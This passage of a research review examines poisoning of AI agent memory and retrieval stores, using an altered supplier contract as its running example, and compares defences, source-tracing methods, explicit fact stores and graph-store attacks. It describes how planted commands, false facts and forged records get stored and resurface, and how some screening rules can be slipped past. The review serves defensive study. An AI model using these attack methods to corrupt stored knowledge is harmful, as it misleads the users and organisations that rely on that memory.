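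The MemPoison rates are probably somewhat too high. A program assigned the labels by comparing words. In a sample that Gao and colleagues checked by hand, the program had labelled at least 256 responses as corrupted, and the human annotators considered 63 of those ambiguous.

The paper's main results also combine four kinds of content. Only 277 of the cases are false facts, while 661 are false preferences, 157 are false statements about the current state of a task and 132 are instructions. So 57% isn't the rate at which models treat false facts in a fact store as true.

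### Screening notes before the system saves them

Gao and colleagues also tried keeping false records out or ranking them lower. The table shows how often the models still gave the attacker's response.

| Defence | Harmful alone | Harmful together | Harmful later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Rank notes by the reliability of their source | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Check new notes against existing ones | 5% | 23% | 28% |
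| Have a model judge each new note | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Combine source ranking, the check against existing notes and a filter for unusual notes | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The check against existing notes looks excellent at the first level, but it might well miss the altered notice period. It gives each new note a risk score

risk = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u

and rejects the note if the score exceeds 0.58. Here a is the overlap in wording with a trusted note, s is 1 if the two disagree about something like a web or email address, and u is 1 if the new note contains words such as "update" or "replace". Suppose a trusted note gives 90 days and a new one gives 30 in otherwise identical words. If the software doesn't treat a plain number like an address, the score can't exceed 0.45, and the system saves the false note. A genuine note saying that an amendment updates the period to 60 days could score up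 to 0.65, and the system might reject it.

The harm from such mistakes is hard to see in the results. Accuracy without an attack stayed near 94%, but for several of these defences the researchers wrote the background records into memory without screening them. They set the adjustable thresholds aiming to keep 85% of legitimate notes, which would mean losing about one in seven. In a separate test, a system that refused every new note gave the attacker's response only 3.7% of the time, but it correctly answered only 2.2% of the questions that depended on a genuine update.

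### Agents that save and read more

Dash and colleagues draw the clearest distinction between stored commands and false facts. They ran 3,240 attack cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For each agent, the table shows how often it stored the false content, how often stored content affected a later session, and the product of these two rates.

| False content | OpenClaw: stored | Used once stored | Both | Hermes: stored | Used once stored | Both |
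|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command that waits for a routine reply from the user | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Message repeated across sources | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| False fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |

False facts did less damage than commands on both agents, but on Hermes they still reached a later session more than a quarter of the time. Even these "facts" were meant to change what the agent did. For example, one presents re-entering a password on an outside website as standard procedure. A false notice period doesn't call for any suspicious action, so the model may be more likely to repeat it, although this test can't confirm that.

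Results differ more between the agents than between facts and commands. Hermes saves more, condenses its notes once they reach 2,200 characters, and loads its memory into every new session. OpenClaw saves more selectively and reads its notes only when the model decides to search them. Dash and colleagues conclude that saving and reading memory often helps an agent with long tasks but also exposes it to more false entries.

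Their evidence for the second half of that claim is good, although it compares two different agents rather than one agent with different settings. They didn't measure how well either agent did its ordinary work. MemPoison supports the first half, but only for the extreme case of a system that rejects every new note.

Filters designed for prompt injection don't resolve this tension. Dash and colleagues tried four of them without retraining them. In the table below, "visible commands" includes repeated messages, and "disguised content" covers false facts, false records of past successes and false procedures.

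| Filter | Visible commands caught | Disguised content caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |

PromptArmor is clearly the best of these, but it still missed more than half of the disguised content. Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be a nuisance. If one text in a thousand contains disguised false content, PromptArmor would flag about 23 harmless texts for every false one it catches.

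### Tracing an answer back to its source

When prevention fails, someone has to work out which text caused the wrong answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, present RAGOrigin, a method for finding the responsible texts in a document collection. It starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported, and then works as follows:

1. The software ranks the collection by similarity to the question and divides it into groups of the size that the model normally reads.
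2. It has the model answer from each group in turn, and stops once enough groups have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. This leaves a small part of the collection to examine.
3. It scores each remaining text on its similarity to the question, how closely its meaning matches the question, and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The final score is the average of the three after scaling.
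4. A clustering program separates the high scorers from the rest, so nobody has to choose a threshold or guess how many false texts there are.

Zhang and colleagues report high accuracy, with low rates of false alarms and missed texts, across 15 attacks and seven datasets, one with 16.7 million texts. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so a company could use it with a commercial model.

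It could help the company with the altered contract, because it would look for every file that leads the model to answer 30 days, including copies made in good faith. But it relies on a user who already knows that the answer is wrong, and the employee doesn't. It also assumes that false texts match the question unusually well, as planted ones tend to, and a long contract with one wrong number might not stand out from other contracts that way.

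RAGOrigin searches a collection, so it would find the assistant's note only if the company included the assistant's memory in the search. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with memory directly and examines how much one retrieved note contributed to what an agent did.

The method compares two runs. The software saves the state of the task just before the agent acts, then lets the agent continue with all its notes. It then returns to the saved state, has a language model remove anything harmful from one note, and lets the agent continue again. Everything else stays the same, including the random seed. The software repeats the comparison and takes a majority vote on four questions: whether the action changed, whether an attack stopped working, whether a rule violation disappeared, and whether the task now succeeded.

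In the paper's example, an agent booking a flight has retrieved five notes. One looks odd to the usual filters but is harmless. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address, and only a change to that note prevents the theft. Testing notes by changing them therefore has an advantage over judging them by appearance, but with five notes the software has to run the rest of the task five extra times before every action. Pan and colleagues instead do these comparisons in advance and train a smaller model to predict the results. During a task, that model scores each note's risk in a single pass, and the system neutralises any note above a set level. They report that the model identifies harmful notes accurately and runs fast enough for live use.

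DriftGuard is better suited to stored instructions than to false facts. The model that edits a note has to remove what is harmful and keep what is true. It can recognise an order to send money to a stranger, but it has no basis for removing a false notice period of "30 days". The questions about attacks and rule violations wouldn't help either, because a wrong notice period doesn't break any rule.

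Changing one note at a time can also fail when two notes contain the same error. Gao and colleagues use a measure that shows why:

interaction = (effect of removing A) + (effect of removing B) − (effect of removing both)

Suppose the effect of a removal is 1 if the false answer disappears and 0 if it remains. The interaction is the sum of the two separate effects minus the effect of removing both. If the answer depends on two fragments together, removing either one corrects it, and the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If both notes contain the 30-day figure, removing either one changes nothing, and the interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. In that case, a test that removed only one note at a time would not identify either as a cause.

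### Why deleting the original is not enough

Duplicate notes are common because using a false note can produce another one. When the assistant tells the employee that she has until 1 December, its answer becomes part of that session, and the system may save the date as a new note. The new note doesn't contain the words "30 days" or name the contract file, so a search for either could miss it, and deleting the original note would leave the wrong deadline in place.

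Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often this happened with their planted instructions. For each later session in which the instruction came back from memory, they recorded whether it came from entries written in the first session, entries written or changed afterwards, or both. The last column gives the calculated share of these sessions in which the instruction came from at least one later entry, when the text was tailored to the memory system.

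| Memory system | Original entries only | Later entries only | Both | At least one later entry, tailored text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60% | 8% | 32% | 63% |
| Memora | 62% | 7% | 31% | 52% |
| Letta | 77% | 2% | 21% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 78% | 1% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 82% | 5% | 13% | 37% |

If someone had deleted only the original entries, a later entry would still have brought the instruction back in roughly 18% to 40% of these sessions with the ordinary text and 37% to 63% with the tailored text. MemoryDojo left retrieved notes out of the record that each session saved, so old entries weren't copied directly into new ones. A system that saves everything in the prompt would presumably produce more duplicates, so it might do worse.

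Deletion works well when it is complete. In MemPoison, the researchers deleted every record that came from the planted text, then reran the search and the question. This corrected 90% to 96% of the corrupted answers, depending on the level. However, they knew exactly which records to delete, and the agent had done no other work in the meantime that could have produced more.

An administrator usually has no such list. Restoring a backup from before the false text arrived would remove the derived notes too, along with every true note saved since. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each entry came from. For the employee's assistant, that record would have to link the 30-day note to the contract file, and the 1 December note to the 30-day note, so that a correction to the file could also be applied to both notes.

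## Whether explicit fact stores make false entries easier to detect

The 1 December note is easier to link to the 30-day note, and the 30-day note to the contract file, if each note holds a single fact. An explicit fact store keeps each fact as a separate entry that software can look up directly, usually with a subject, a relation, a value and a record of the source. Developers mostly adopt these stores to make facts easier to retrieve. Whether they also make false facts easier to find depends largely on what checks the software runs on the entries.

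### Four places to keep a notice period

Facts are hardest to inspect in a model's weights. *ExplicitLM* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a fact learned in training depends on parameters in many layers, so nobody can read it directly from the model, and changing one fact may disturb others. Plain text is readable, but a paragraph often mixes several facts with opinions and exceptions. A vector index makes text easier to find by similarity but doesn't change what the text contains.

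In an explicit store, the altered contract might produce this entry:

(supplier contract, notice period, 30 days, copy in the shared collection)

| Where the fact is | How someone finds it | How someone corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Ask the model | Retrain the model or edit its weights |
| Plain text | Read it or search for words | Edit every text that repeats it |
| Vector index | Search for similar text | Edit the text and index it again |
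| Explicit fact store | Look up the subject and relation | Change the entry |

Many systems combine these. For example, a knowledge graph links entries that share a subject or value, and software often searches the graph with vectors too.

Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) make the general argument for explicit stores in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*. They work for xmemory, which develops one. They point out that similarity search returns text about a topic, which may not contain the fact in question. It also returns only the best matches, so it can't reliably list every contract with a 30-day notice period or confirm that there are none. They accept that similarity search remains useful for exploring a subject.

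### The case for separate entries

The argument that explicit stores help with false entries rests on five premises:

1. Software can separate the facts in a document without changing their meaning.
2. Some relations have only one correct value at a time.
3. Software can find conflicts by comparing the values.
4. Each entry shows where it came from.
5. Someone can correct one entry without disturbing the others.

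Separating the facts is easy when a termination clause gives a single notice period. It is harder when the contract normally requires 90 days' notice but only 30 after three late deliveries. A store with one field for the notice period would have to drop the condition, and a store with two entries would seem to contradict itself unless it also had a field for conditions. In ExplicitLM, an entry holds at most 16 tokens, which is enough for the height of the Eiffel Tower but not for most contract clauses.

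Two different notice periods for the same contract suggest a mistake, because a contract normally has only one at a time, but two different delivery addresses don't, because it may have several. Somebody therefore has to tell the software which relations take a single value. The store also has to record when each value applied, because an amendment can make two notice periods correct for different dates. *MemGraphRAG* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports three kinds of conflict in automatically built graphs: facts that can't both be true, facts that were true at different times, and facts stated at different levels of detail. Only the first kind necessarily includes an error.

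With the relations and dates in place, the software can apply a simple rule:

conflict = same subject + same relation + overlapping dates + different values

Easier detection of contradictions is the strongest argument for explicit fact stores. A collection of 100,000 statements contains about 5 billion pairs, far too many for a language model to compare. If the statements are stored as entries, ordinary code can group them by subject and relation and compare only the few in each group. If an entry from the signed original of a supplier contract gave 90 days and another entry gave 30, the code would immediately flag the conflict. It would miss the conflict if one entry used the name "supplier contract" and the other "paper supply agreement", unless it had a record that both names referred to the same document. The code also can't determine which figure is wrong.

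The source field helps a person tell which of two conflicting entries is false, because they can compare the source files and see that only one is signed. If the store also records where each copy came from, they can see that five entries giving 30 days come from the same document and aren't independent evidence. The source field doesn't help if the altered copy is the only source.

Correcting the entry is straightforward, although entries derived from it, such as the 1 December deadline, need correcting too.

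### When the store holds only the false value

If the company never indexed the signed original, the store has only one notice period for the contract, and it is false. Even a perfect conflict check would pass it, because no other entry contradicts it.

The chance that a conflict check finds a false entry is therefore

(chance that the store also holds the correct value) × (chance that the software matches the two entries) × (chance that the check flags them once matched)

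If the store contains the correct value for 30% of false entries, and the other two steps each work 90% of the time, the check finds about 24% of false entries. Making those two steps perfect would raise this only to 30%. Adding the legal department's signed contracts to the store could raise it much further.

An explicit fact store can still help reveal a false entry when the correct value is missing, because someone can list the same field across many records. Suppose 190 of the company's 200 supplier contracts are listed as requiring 90 days' notice and ten as requiring 30, one of which was altered. A lawyer could find the altered entry in an afternoon by comparing those ten with the signed originals. If the contracts were stored only as text, she would first have to find the notice clause in all 200 files. This method wouldn't work if 30 days were common or if the forger had changed the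 figure to a more typical one.

Rules about allowed values are even weaker checks. A rule that notice periods must be between 0 and 365 days would reject an entry of 900 days but accept a false entry of 30 days.

### Thirty-three errors out of fifty

*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory systems detect false information. The paper's own system, MOSAIC, stores facts about events, people and relationships in a graph. Before saving a new fact, it retrieves the most similar existing entries and uses a language model to check whether the new fact contradicts any of them. If there is a contradiction, MOSAIC updates the old entry, rejects the new one, or flags both for a person to review.

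The researchers put 50 errors into clinical guidelines on high blood pressure. One error changed the target blood pressure from below 130/80 to below 160/100. Others swapped the conditions under which a drug is unsafe or made two rules inconsistent. Each system read the corrupted text, and the researchers counted how many errors it identified.

MOSAIC detected 33 of the 50 errors, or 66%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 52% to 78%. Of the six other systems, A-MEM and OpenAI's memory feature did best, detecting 7 errors each (14%, with an interval of about 7% to 26%). The other four detected between one and three each. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large, but several other factors could.

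The most important difference is that MOSAIC checks for conflicts when it saves a fact, while Zhao and colleagues say that the other systems don't. The test therefore compares a graph that has this check with systems that lack it. One of those systems, Zep, is also a knowledge graph according to its paper's title, and it detected one error, so a graph alone evidently did little to help detect errors.

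MOSAIC also used a different language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus from 2026, while the other systems used OpenAI's much older GPT-4o. The newer model may be better at detecting contradictions. It may also have detected some errors using blood pressure guidelines it learned in training, which wouldn't be possible with a private contract that was not in its training data.

Zhao and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, the share of true entries that the check wrongly flags. Without one, the detection count is hard to interpret, because a system that flagged every sentence would have detected all 50 errors. A fair comparison would also need to count how many correct statements in the guidelines were flagged.

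The researchers attribute about 60% of the errors that MOSAIC missed to contradictions between entries too far apart in the graph for the check to compare, and about 40% to numbers that were wrong but plausible. These shares must be rough, since only 5 of the 17 missed errors, or 29%, were numerical. Still, a model might miss a false notice period of 30 days because the number is plausible.

The order in which facts arrive could matter too. MOSAIC gives each new value a confidence score based on how directly someone stated it, how specific it is, and whether it agrees with what the system already stores. The altered clause would score well on directness and specificity. If the system read it before the signed original, the correct figure would seem inconsistent with the stored value.

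### The same memory with and without a graph

Another test in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of structure. It uses HaluMem, a benchmark for what memory systems save from conversations, which has medium and long versions. The systems compared include Mem0, which stores extracted facts, and a variant of Mem0 that adds a graph but no conflict check. The figures for both systems come from the original HaluMem paper.

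| Memory system | True memories saved (medium) | False memories rejected (medium) | True memories saved (long) | False memories rejected (long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 57% | 3% | 88% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43% | 56% | 2% | 88% |
| MOSAIC | 84% | 70% | 91% | 36% |

Adding the graph to Mem0 made almost no difference. Both versions extract separate facts, so the result doesn't compare entries with plain text. But it suggests that links between facts don't keep false memories out unless software uses the links to do that.

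The table also shows why a high rejection rate can mislead. On the long version, Mem0 rejected 88% of the false memories, apparently mainly because it saved hardly anything. MOSAIC saved far more true memories but let in nearly two-thirds of the false ones, so its 66% detection rate on the medical guidelines doesn't carry over to every kind of false information.

### How many alerts would be right

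The missing false-alarm rate matters because false entries are usually rare. If a store contained 100,000 entries and 100 were false, a check with MOSAIC's 66% detection rate would flag 66 of the false ones. If the check also wrongly flagged 1% of the 99,900 true entries, it would raise 999 false alarms.

share of alerts that are right = 66 / (66 + 999) ≈ 6%

So about 16 in every 17 alerts would point to a true entry. The uncertainty in the detection rate hardly affects this, since about 5% of alerts would be right if the detection rate were 52%, and about 7% if it were 78%. The false-alarm rate has a much larger effect.

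| False-alarm rate | False entries flagged | True entries flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 66 | 10 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 66 | 100 | 40% |
| 1% | 66 | 999 | 6% |
| 10% | 66 | 9,990 | 0.7% |

Alerts could be useful even if only 6% of them identify false entries. At two minutes each, a person could review all 1,065 alerts in about 36 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours for the whole store. She would find two-thirds of the false entries in about 1% of the time if she had independent evidence for each one and stayed attentive through hundreds of false alarms. The other 34 false entries would remain, and people might trust them more because they had passed a check.

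Genuine changes could also trigger alerts. If 2,000 of the 100,000 facts changed during a year, each new value would conflict with an old one, and the software would have to distinguish these updates from errors. If it flagged them all, reviewers would have to deal with 2,000 alerts about genuine changes.

### Perfect recall of whatever is stored

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, report 100% accuracy for an explicit store, which could easily be mistaken for a result about false facts. Each entry, or "Knowledge Object", has a subject, a relation, a value and a source. A small model turns a question into a subject and relation, software looks up that exact combination, and a larger model writes the answer from the entry.

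The researchers tested the store with up to 10,000 invented facts about how strongly drug compounds act on their targets. The store and ordinary RAG both returned the right value every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got nearly everything right with the facts in its prompt, until there were too many to fit.

The explicit store had a clear advantage when many statements were nearly identical. On a set of 40 documents in ten groups of near-duplicates, similarity search ranked the right document first only 20% of the time. Matching on exact keys raised this to 100%. Zahn and Chana call these near-duplicates "adversarial facts", but they aren't falsified. For example, two statements about how strongly one cancer drug acts on two different proteins can both be true.

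This precision would help the company's assistant avoid confusing the supplier's contract with another one, but the store would also return the altered figure every time. In the main test, each subject and relation had exactly one value, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched that value. If someone had changed the value in the store, repeating the changed value would have counted as correct recall.

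When Claude condensed 2,000 of these facts to about one thirty-seventh of their length, it could then answer only 40% of the questions about them and said it lacked the information for the rest. The explicit store kept every fact, so a false notice period that might drop out of a summary by chance would stay in the store until someone removed it.

### Screening answers against an outside graph

A store can also provide independent evidence for checking answers that came from elsewhere. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this approach in a study of false training data, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025). Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors, but they still scored as well as uncorrupted models on standard medical benchmarks.

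Their defence compares the medical relationships stated in an answer with those in a biomedical knowledge graph, and flags relationships that the graph doesn't support. It caught 91.9% of harmful content. The paper gives an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught (R) with the share of alerts that were right (P). Solving for P gives

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

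About one alert in five was wrong. That share would probably be higher in practice, because harmful answers would be rarer than in a test. For example, if half of the test passages were harmful, about 23% of the harmless ones would have triggered alerts. At that rate, if only 1% of answers in ordinary use were harmful, about 4% of alerts would be right.

This is still better evidence for explicit stores than the recall tests, because the graph did not come from the model or its corrupted training data, so an error in that data would not automatically appear in the graph. By contrast, in He's test with building regulations, the verifier compared answers with the planted passages and assigned higher confidence to the wrong answers.

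The method depends on how complete and accurate the graph is. If a new treatment hasn't been added to the graph, the method could flag a correct statement about it. It could also pass a false statement that appears in the graph. For the supplier contract, the equivalent would be a small register of key terms, which the legal department fills in from signed originals and other employees can't edit. An assistant could compare its answer with the register before replying. The register would help because someone had checked its contents, and its structure would make the comparison quick.

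### What remains after someone deletes an entry

Explicit stores are appealing in large part because people can correct entries one at a time. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested how well deletion works. Limited memory language models learn during training to look facts up in a database, so that they keep fewer facts in their weights. Deleting a fact from the database should leave the model unable to give it.

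The researchers tested the model on each fact under three conditions: with the full database, after deleting the fact and every entry that expressed it under another name, and after the same deletion with the database switched off. If the model still answered correctly with the database off, the answer must have come from its weights or a guess. If, after the deletion, it answered correctly only with the database on, another entry must have led it to the answer.

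Across 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time with the database off and between 0.7% and 13.6% of the time with it on, depending on what else the database contained. The last column shows the rate after deletion divided by the rate before it.

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion | After as a share of before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original database | 46% | 0.7% | 2% |
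| One plain entry per fact | 33% | 3.7% | 11% |
| Facts under alternative names | 33% | 6.2% | 19% |
| Similar facts with different answers | 46% | 7.2% | 16% |
| Other entries with the same answer | 33% | 13.6% | 41% |

The model often failed to give these facts even before deletion, so 13.6% understates how often correct answers survived it. In the worst database, the model still gave roughly two-fifths of its correct answers after deletion. For example, after the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model answered from another entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of government.

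Raeesi and Roed deleted true facts, but a false one could survive deletion in the same way. An entry for "time required to end the supply agreement" might still give 30 days after someone had deleted the notice period. Deletion can also produce a new error, because the software returned the closest remaining entry even when nothing matched well. In one case, the model named New York City as the capital because the closest entry was about the country's largest city. With contracts, the model could give the notice period from another supplier's contract. A store that returns "not found", as Knowledge Objects can, would be safer.

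These results come from one small model with 382 million parameters, and the specially built databases contained only 100 to 240 facts each. The 0.11% figure also doesn't apply to ordinary models, which learn many facts in training. The researchers suggest storing alternative names as pointers to a single record, so that one correction applies to all of them. This seems safer than their other suggestion, deleting every entry similar to the target, which could also remove the notice periods of other contracts.

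### Attacks on graph stores

If structure alone exposed false facts, attacks on graph-based systems should mostly fail. Older attacks do work less well against these systems. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the PoisonedRAG attack on ordinary RAG and on GraphRAG and LightRAG, which first turn documents into a graph.

| Questions | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
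|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88% | 58% | 60% |
| Geography | 72% | 59% | 62% |
| Medicine | 70% | 59% | 57% |
| Computer security | 97% | 68% | 63% |

The attack still succeeded on more than half the questions in every set. The researchers attribute the lower rates to how these systems build and search the graph. The model that extracts facts sometimes leaves out the false claim, or selects the correct one when given both. The search also favours well-connected entries, and a new false entry usually has few connections. So the false claims had less influence, but the systems didn't identify them as false or alert anyone.

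The same preference for well-connected entries would work against a correct but isolated one, such as last week's amendment. It also offers little protection against attacks designed for graphs. Liang and colleagues developed one that succeeded up to 98% of the time. Their attack exploits relations that several answers may depend on. In the contract example, the employee's answer, the manager's summary and the deadline all depend on the same notice period, so one false entry affects all three.

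*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that older attacks had success rates up to 80% lower against graph-based RAG than against ordinary RAG. But false facts presented as later developments could still mislead the system, because the model treated them as current. A forged date therefore defeats the conflict rule, much as the invented amendments misled the system in He's thesis.

In *ShadowMerge*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that a memory can store facts in a structured form without checking them. They tested Mem0's graph memory with several users sharing one memory and an attacker who had only an ordinary account. The attack added a false value beside the true one, under the same subject and an equivalent relation. It succeeded 93.8% of the time on average, about 50 percentage points more than the best earlier attack.

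According to the conflict rule above, this should be one of the easiest kinds of false entry to find. But Luo and colleagues explain that current graph memories save both values without resolving the disagreement, so the model that writes the answer has to choose between them. Filters on incoming text didn't reliably stop the attack either. Storage alone doesn't protect against it. In MemoryDojo, too, Graphiti's graph saved nearly all the planted instructions.

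Ordinary RAG was more vulnerable to PoisonedRAG in all four sets of questions, so a company shouldn't conclude from these attacks that plain text is safer. The attacks show that a company can't count on a graph to reveal false entries without a working conflict check. Nobody appears to have tested the ShadowMerge attack against MOSAIC's conflict check.

### Errors that the store adds

Turning text into entries also creates mistakes. Petrov and colleagues report that the best version of their system extracted 90.42% of objects correctly (an object is one structured record, such as a contract), but only 62.67% of its outputs were entirely correct. Small error rates add up across objects. If each object independently had a 90.42% chance of being correct, an output with five would be entirely correct about 60% of the time.

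An object can count as wrong because of a single field, and the test documents may be harder than ordinary company documents. Even so, extraction errors could easily outnumber forged facts. If 9.6% of the 100,000 entries in the earlier example were wrong, the store would contain about 9,600 errors. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 87% of a check's alerts would be correct, but most alerts would flag extraction errors rather than forged facts.

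The source field helps most with extraction errors, because opening the source reveals a misreading. When two facts conflict in MemGraphRAG, a system by Wu and colleagues, a model compares the evidence in the original passages before it removes or merges anything. That should resolve many extraction errors. For the altered contract, the passages would give 30 days and 90 days just as clearly as the entries do, so the model would still need some reason to prefer one file.

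Keeping the original text also lets developers rebuild the store. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a two-layer memory that keeps the original material unchanged in one layer and entries derived from it in the other. Each entry is labelled with its source and the version of the software that extracted it. Developers can fix faulty extraction software and derive the entries again. But if the source itself was false, the company would have to mark it as withdrawn before rebuilding, or the 30-day entry would come back.

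### The appearance of certainty

Critics could object that structure makes weak evidence look strong. If a margin note that reads "30 days, legal to confirm" is stored as (supplier contract, notice period, 30 days), the entry looks like an official record and no longer shows that the figure is provisional. Software that looks it up will give the same answer every time, and people may take this consistency as a sign that the answer is right.

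Developers' language can add to this impression. Petrov and colleagues describe queries over "verified records". Their checks can establish that an entry has the required fields and that the software extracted it accurately from a conversation, but a false entry can pass every check if the person in the conversation was wrong.

A better design can answer part of the objection by adding a field for whether someone has confirmed the value and requiring the assistant to say whether it has been confirmed. In one of the xmemory examples, a user describes trying one database, finding it too slow and switching to another. The store keeps the abandoned database as a separate entry with the status "rejected", so nobody mistakes it for the current one. It could also keep the notice period with the status "unconfirmed".

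A status field can record doubt about a fact only if the store's designers include the field and the software detects the doubt in the text. A carefully altered clause contains no such doubt, so its entry would probably have the status "active". None of these studies measured whether people trust a structured entry more than the sentence it came from.

### Separating structure from checking

No published study appears to have tested the two parts of the idea separately. Doing so would require four versions of the same memory system:

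| Storage | No conflict check | Conflict check |
|---|---|---|
| Text passages | A | B |
| Separate entries with sources | C | D |

All four would use the same language model, documents and false statements. Versions B and D would also have the same number of model calls for their checks, so that neither got more chances to notice an error. If each letter stands for that version's detection rate, then

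effect of structure alone = C − A

effect of checking alone = B − A

extra effect of combining them = (D − C) − (B − A)

The test should use invented or private facts, because a model could recognise errors in public guidelines from its training. Some false statements should have a correct version elsewhere in the memory, and others should be the only statement on the subject. The test should also include genuine amendments, since a check that rejects all of them would be useless.

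A reliable comparison would have to be larger than the test of MOSAIC. Researchers would need roughly 150 errors per version to reliably distinguish a detection rate of 66% from one of 50% if they tested each version on different errors, and probably fewer if they tested every version on the same ones. They would also need about 1,500 true statements to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about half a percentage point. People with access to the sources should then review the alerts, because flagging a conflict does little good if the reviewer keeps the wrong figure.

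In the MemPoison study, checking new notes against existing ones reduced false responses much more than splitting passages into separate facts did, at least for records that were harmful by themselves. This hints at what such an experiment might find, but the two results come from different parts of the study, so they can't settle the question. If version B did as well as version D, a company could leave its contracts as text and spend the money on the check.
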